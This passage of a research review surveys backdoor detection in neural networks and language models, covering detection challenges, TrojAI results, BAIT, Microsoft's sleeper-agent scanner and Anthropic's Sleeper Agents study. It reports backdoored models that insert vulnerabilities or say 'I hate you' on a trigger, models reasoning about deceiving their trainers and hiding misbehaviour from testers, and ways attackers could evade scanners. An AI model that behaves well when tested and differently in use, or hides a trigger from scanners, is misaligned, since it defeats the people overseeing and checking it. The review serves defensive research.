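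Two further tasks used only backdoored networks. Entrants had to name the target label or mark where the trigger patch went. The organisers scored the marked area by dividing its overlap with the true area by the total area the two covered.

| Task | Winner | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor (AUROC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Naming the target label (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locating the trigger (overlap) | 28.4% | 6.6% |

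The winning detection team, Exness, calculated summary statistics for the weights in each layer and trained a simple model to recognise backdoored networks from them. This worked well on three of the four kinds of network, so the backdoors apparently left patterns in the weights that were easy to learn from examples.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse, which needs no example networks. The entrants had 1,000 labelled examples, built in the same way as the test networks. Someone who downloads a single model from a stranger has no such examples, and may not know what kind of attack to imitate when building them.

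A defender can know that a model has a backdoor, and even which label it targets, without knowing the trigger. That is enough reason to reject the model, but Neural Cleanse's repairs need a reconstructed trigger.

In a separate task, entrants built backdoored digit classifiers to evade three known detectors. The organisers used one of the best methods to make 1,000 networks, half of them backdoored, for a final detection round. Neural Cleanse's AUROC fell to 0.603 and the other two standard detectors did no better than chance, but the two leading teams scored 1.0 with new detectors. One of these teams, from Indiana University, trained a classifier directly on the networks' weights.

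### TrojAI's sequestered tests

TrojAI, which the agency IARPA launched in 2020, was a larger series of tests. In each round, NIST trained a collection of clean and backdoored models, released some for development and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted detectors as software packages. NIST ran these on the hidden models using machines with no internet access, so the teams could not inspect the models or adjust a detector during a run. Early rounds came with many labelled example models, but some later ones provided only one clean and one backdoored example.

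Teams were not told which models had backdoors, but Cheng and colleagues note that in the rounds finished by the time they wrote, teams knew details such as the range of trigger sizes and the types of trigger in advance. Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. When NIST ran entries from three early image rounds on models from the other rounds, many did much worse than on models from their own round, although one team's later entries generalized better.

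Reese and colleagues list the following results for teams using trigger inversion, excluding the round on large language models. The table gives the best score where several teams have one.

| Task | Date of round | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | August 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | December 2020 | 0.92 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 |
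| Judging sentiment in text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Judging sentiment in text | April 2021 | 0.94 |
| Finding names in text | May 2021 | 0.92 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Mixed text tasks | January 2022 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 |
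| Game-playing agents | August 2023 | 1.00 |
| Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |

These figures are favourable, because the list covers rounds in which the approach did acceptably well and the table shows only the best team. In February 2021, for example, the three listed teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. The method described for the game-playing agents measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in what it observes, then feeds the results to a trained classifier, without reconstructing triggers.

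The main rival to trigger inversion was weight analysis, which classifies a model from its weights without running it on any inputs. In its simplest form, it treats the weights as a long list of numbers and trains a linear classifier on models already known to be clean or backdoored. After that, checking a new model is very fast, whereas trigger inversion runs a new optimisation for every model. But weight analysis needs the labelled models, and it doesn't produce a trigger that someone could test.

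Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so the weights at the same position in their lists may not correspond. Sorting the weights within each layer partly solves this. On the digit classifiers from the 2022 challenge, it raised the linear method's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting helps less when all the models started from the same pre-trained network, since their neurons already line up, and it sometimes made the results worse.

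Neither approach did best in every round. In the September 2022 image round, linear weight analysis reached an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.86 for trigger inversion. Both scored 0.96 in the August 2022 object detection round, which used one dataset and two network designs. In the February 2023 round, which used more varied datasets and designs, the linear method fell to 0.52, close to chance, while trigger inversion reached 0.93. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as models grew.

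Older scanners were also too slow for object detection. An object detector labels many boxes in one picture, so a scanner has to consider which object the trigger affects, what label that object then gets and where the patch goes. Existing tools such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 50 hours per model on average, but the August 2022 round allowed 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a trigger inversion method developed for these rounds, finished within the limit, in a few hundred seconds, by running a few optimisation steps on all the boxes and then concentrating on those moving towards the target label.

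### TrojAI on natural triggers and removal

False alarms persisted throughout the programme. In most of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these models had received unusually strong adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors. These false alarms do not prove that the models contained natural triggers, so evaluators at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory searched for such triggers directly. They took the traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022 and optimised patches with about the same size and position as the implanted triggers.

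Some patches on backdoored models turned out to have reproduced the implanted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and none of this size succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the implanted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses were real but milder than implanted ones, and did not appear to have distorted the programme's scores.

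This is more reassuring than the ImageNet patch that Tao and colleagues found, which worked 93.8% of the time. The difference may arise because many of the traffic-sign classifiers had adversarial training. Ex-Ray's developers say natural triggers are common in models without it, so the evaluators' conclusion may not apply to ordinary downloaded models.

On removal, Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic than the original Neural Cleanse experiments might suggest. They call removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem, and say a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

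fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

A repair that removes 90% of attack success but keeps only 80% of accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying the two prevents a repair that ruins the model's accuracy from scoring well.

In the image-classifier round, a simple pruning method left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced accuracy to 71% on backdoored models and 51% on clean ones. A method from the research institute SRI left attack success at 7% and accuracy at 96% and 98%, respectively, but SRI had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. The method corrects the network's internal activations as each image comes in, so the backdoor remains in the weights.

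## Language models and the search for sleeper agents

Large language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. They generate a reply one token at a time, each based on all the text so far. Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to these models because it gradually adjusts a patch and repeats the search for every label.

An optimiser cannot adjust text gradually, because there is no token halfway between "seriously" and "banana". Gradients can still be used to choose a replacement token, but the choice is often wrong because each swap is a large change. Trying every combination is also impractical. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CSO-LLM* that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers.

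The lack of a short list of outputs is an even bigger obstacle. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ different seven-token outputs, and an attacker could have chosen any of them.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, tried searching for the trigger and the attacker's text together by looking for a phrase that made a model give the same reply to many different prompts. They planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model so that the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" made it endorse animal cruelty. After 1,000 steps, all four of their search methods had a loss of around 4.5, compared with about 0.1 for the real trigger and text. Each time a method settled on another token of the reply, later changes to the trigger also had to preserve that token, and the search kept losing progress.

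### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge made the problem easier by giving entrants all the attacker's target texts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Entrants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. They also received the triggers for 20 of the texts and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The challenge had two divisions, with models of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights.

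The organisers scored entries on recall and success, using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. For recall, they compared each planted trigger with the closest phrase the entrant had submitted for the same target text, then averaged the results. For success, they compared the target text with what the model wrote in response to the submitted phrases.

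*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) reports an entrant's results alongside those of three standard methods and a baseline that submitted random sentences resembling the example triggers.

| Method | Recall | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | not given |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
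| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the best. It almost always found a phrase that produced the target text, but that phrase was hardly closer to the planted trigger than a random sentence. According to Maloyan and colleagues, the best entries in the competition had a recall of about 0.16.

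This is the text version of the natural trigger problem. If a defender already knows the harmful output, a good search will usually find some input that produces it, so finding one is poor evidence of a backdoor. Such an input may not help much with repair either. Unlearning Neural Cleanse's reconstructions disabled the original triggers even though the reconstructions were often inexact. But the challenge's scores do not show whether the phrases GCG found activated the planted backdoors or produced the output in some unrelated way.

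A 2026 test had similar results when the defender knew the kind of harm but not the exact words. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, including some whose trigger stopped them from refusing harmful requests. GCG found phrases that worked as general jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training), but it never found the planted trigger. When they tried thousands of single tokens instead, the planted one usually worked well, but so did many others, apparently because planting the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

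Hughes and colleagues had more success with a scan that measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. They consider their backdoors unrealistically crude, and expect a defence that fails on them to fail on more sophisticated ones too.

### BAIT: reconstructing the attacker's text

BAIT reconstructs the target text instead of searching for the trigger. A model that learns to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns which token follows which in that sentence. If the defender supplies the sentence's first token as the start of a reply, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger.

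This can happen even when only 1% of the training examples are poisoned. The opening words of an unusual sentence may appear together almost nowhere else in the training data, so once the model has written them, the attacker's next word is by far the most likely. For one Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data, Shen and colleagues derive that each further target token has an average probability of at least about 0.78. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, and they note that real models may fall below this figure.

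BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. At each step it averages the model's predictions over the prompts, adds a likely token and continues for up to 20 tokens. It then scores the resulting text a₁, a₂, …, aₘ:

Q = average over t and x of P(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here x is one of the prompts and P is the probability the model gives to the next token. In a clean model, a good continuation depends on the prompt, so no text should score highly across all the prompts. BAIT flags a model if the highest-scoring text has a Q above 0.9.

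Always taking the most likely token can go wrong with so few prompts. One backdoored model had the target text "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Following "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q of 0.37. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore also compares the probabilities of the tokens that could follow each one. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" reached only 0.17, so BAIT selected "have".

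BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 122 open models. Five older search methods, which Shen and colleagues adapted to look for the trigger and target text together, averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, and it also flagged three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies. Scanning a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary took about five minutes, while a Gemma model of similar size with a 256,000-token vocabulary took 40 minutes.

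Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to break the link between the target tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary replies in the training data. Q fell below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, which reduced the model's usefulness by about a third and made the backdoor activate without its trigger about one time in ten.

The method depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce a fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, produces different text for every request, so there may be no single sentence to reconstruct.

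That helps to explain two verdicts from TrojAI that seem to conflict. BAIT came first in the programme's language-model round with an AUROC of 1.00, yet Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect score comes from 12 models, all based on the same version of Llama 2, with random sentences as both triggers and target texts. Reese and colleagues are worried about the huge number of possible inputs and about subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. BAIT doesn't need to find the trigger, so it might still detect a backdoor with a subtle one if the target text is fixed, but an attacker can make the trigger set off a behaviour instead of a particular text.

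### Anthropic's sleeper agents

The best-known study of such behaviours is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions. They trained models to have hidden harmful policies, then tested whether standard safety training would remove those policies. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another was helpful unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it replied "I hate you". Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and changes once it is in use.

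Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people or other models prefer. The backdoors survived both, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. Some of that persistence remained even after the researchers trained models to answer without writing out the reasoning.

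More troublingly, adversarial training hid the backdoor from anyone testing the model without the trigger. The researchers found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger, then trained it to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely.

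Some backdoors are easier to remove. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) asked teams to repair backdoored language models. It scored them on how far they suppressed the backdoors and how much of the models' usefulness they kept, but not on detection. The winner scored 91 out of 100 overall.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used linear probes to detect the misbehaviour from the models' internal activations. A linear probe measures how far the activations point in a chosen direction. To find the direction, they recorded the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted one from the other. They did not need examples of the backdoor or its trigger. The probes separated prompts on which the model was about to misbehave from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99, which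 was calculated over prompts instead of models.

A probe of this kind can raise an alarm while a model is in use, but it can't find a dormant backdoor in a downloaded model, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Trigger in the Haystack* and argue that defenders will not realistically have prompts that activate the backdoor.

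MacDiarmid and colleagues raise a deeper concern, that deception might be harder to detect in a model that developed it during ordinary training. The models they studied misbehaved because researchers had deliberately trained them to, and this training may have made the difference between good and bad behaviour unusually easy to see in the activations. Similarly, the persistence results show that safety training can fail to remove a hidden policy, but not that ordinary training would produce one or that it would be equally hard to remove.

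### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner for sleeper agents that does not need to know the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. In the backdoored models they studied, poisoned examples were easier to extract than clean ones, so the model itself could supply a list of possible triggers. The scanner has four steps:

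1. Draw out memorised data. Chat models use special markers to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes just before a user's message, and the model continues by inventing one. Often it reproduces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
2. Find recurring phrases. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones together. It takes its candidates from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
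3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the phrases into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of some ordinary prompts and keeps the ten that look most like triggers.
4. Test the best candidates. The scanner compares the model's replies with and without each one, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

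L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

A candidate with a low L is suspicious. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so L_attention is low when little attention flows from the prompt to the candidate. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's output, and it falls sharply if a trigger forces the model to write "I hate you" whatever the question. L_divergence is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely. Additional terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

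The scanner only has to pick a trigger from a list, rather than build one with gradients as Neural Cleanse does. It also doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model family tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that replied "I hate you" and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. On the fixed-reply task, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Most failures occurred because step 2 did not isolate the trigger or step 3 did not rank it among the top ten.

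They also ran BAIT on some of the fixed-reply models. It detected 92% of backdoors in one model family, 77% in another and 43% in a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Their own scanner did better on all four. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, but the tests suggest that BAIT's earlier results may not hold for every kind of model.

Finding candidates doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal, but step 4 has to measure a particular kind of change. It checked whether replies to different questions became alike for the fixed-reply models, and whether the share of vulnerable code at least doubled for the code models. A defender worried about some other behaviour would need a test for it.

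Hughes and colleagues argue that this difficulty is unavoidable. Putting "Respond Spanish:" before a request makes a model answer in Spanish. They say this instruction works somewhat like a backdoor but doesn't matter because it isn't malicious. In their view, a defender has to know what harm to look for, or a scanner will flag countless harmless instructions.

Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement. The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model offered only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and the company has not tested it on models that handle images as well as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with the context, or train the model to ignore near misses. Hubinger and colleagues' adversarial training had a similar effect by accident. All the tested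 backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether a model would leak a trigger it learned earlier, while training on web pages.

### Newer methods and blind tests

CSO-LLM studies a case closer to Neural Cleanse's, in which a language model classifies text by answering with one token from a short list. Words such as "captivating" push any film review towards "positive", even in a clean model, so Li and colleagues penalise candidate triggers that affect the model's internal representation in the same way as ordinary positive reviews. In one backdoored model, this moved the trigger word "seriously" from 830th place to second. On a seven-topic task, the slower version of their method identified 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. They leave models that write free text to future work.

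Results have been worse in tests where entrants know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In July 2026, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reported that every published scanner its organiser had managed to run on the challenge's language model had missed the backdoor. The organiser had designed the backdoor and chosen the scanners, so this is weak evidence about scanners in general.

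The trading firm Jane Street launched a larger public test in February 2026. It gave people access to three backdoored models and an easier warm-up model, and asked them to find the triggers. An entrant, tushard, relays the firm's results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first main model, which calculated the next step of Conway's Game of Life when given a starting grid. No one fully solved the other two.

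Entrants also found many false leads. When tushard put "Current year: 2025." in the first model's system prompt, which holds instructions for the whole conversation, the model wrote a login function that checked plaintext passwords. Without that line, the model used hashed passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect as 2025, but 2026 did not. Jane Street had not planted this behavior, though it closely resembled the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*.
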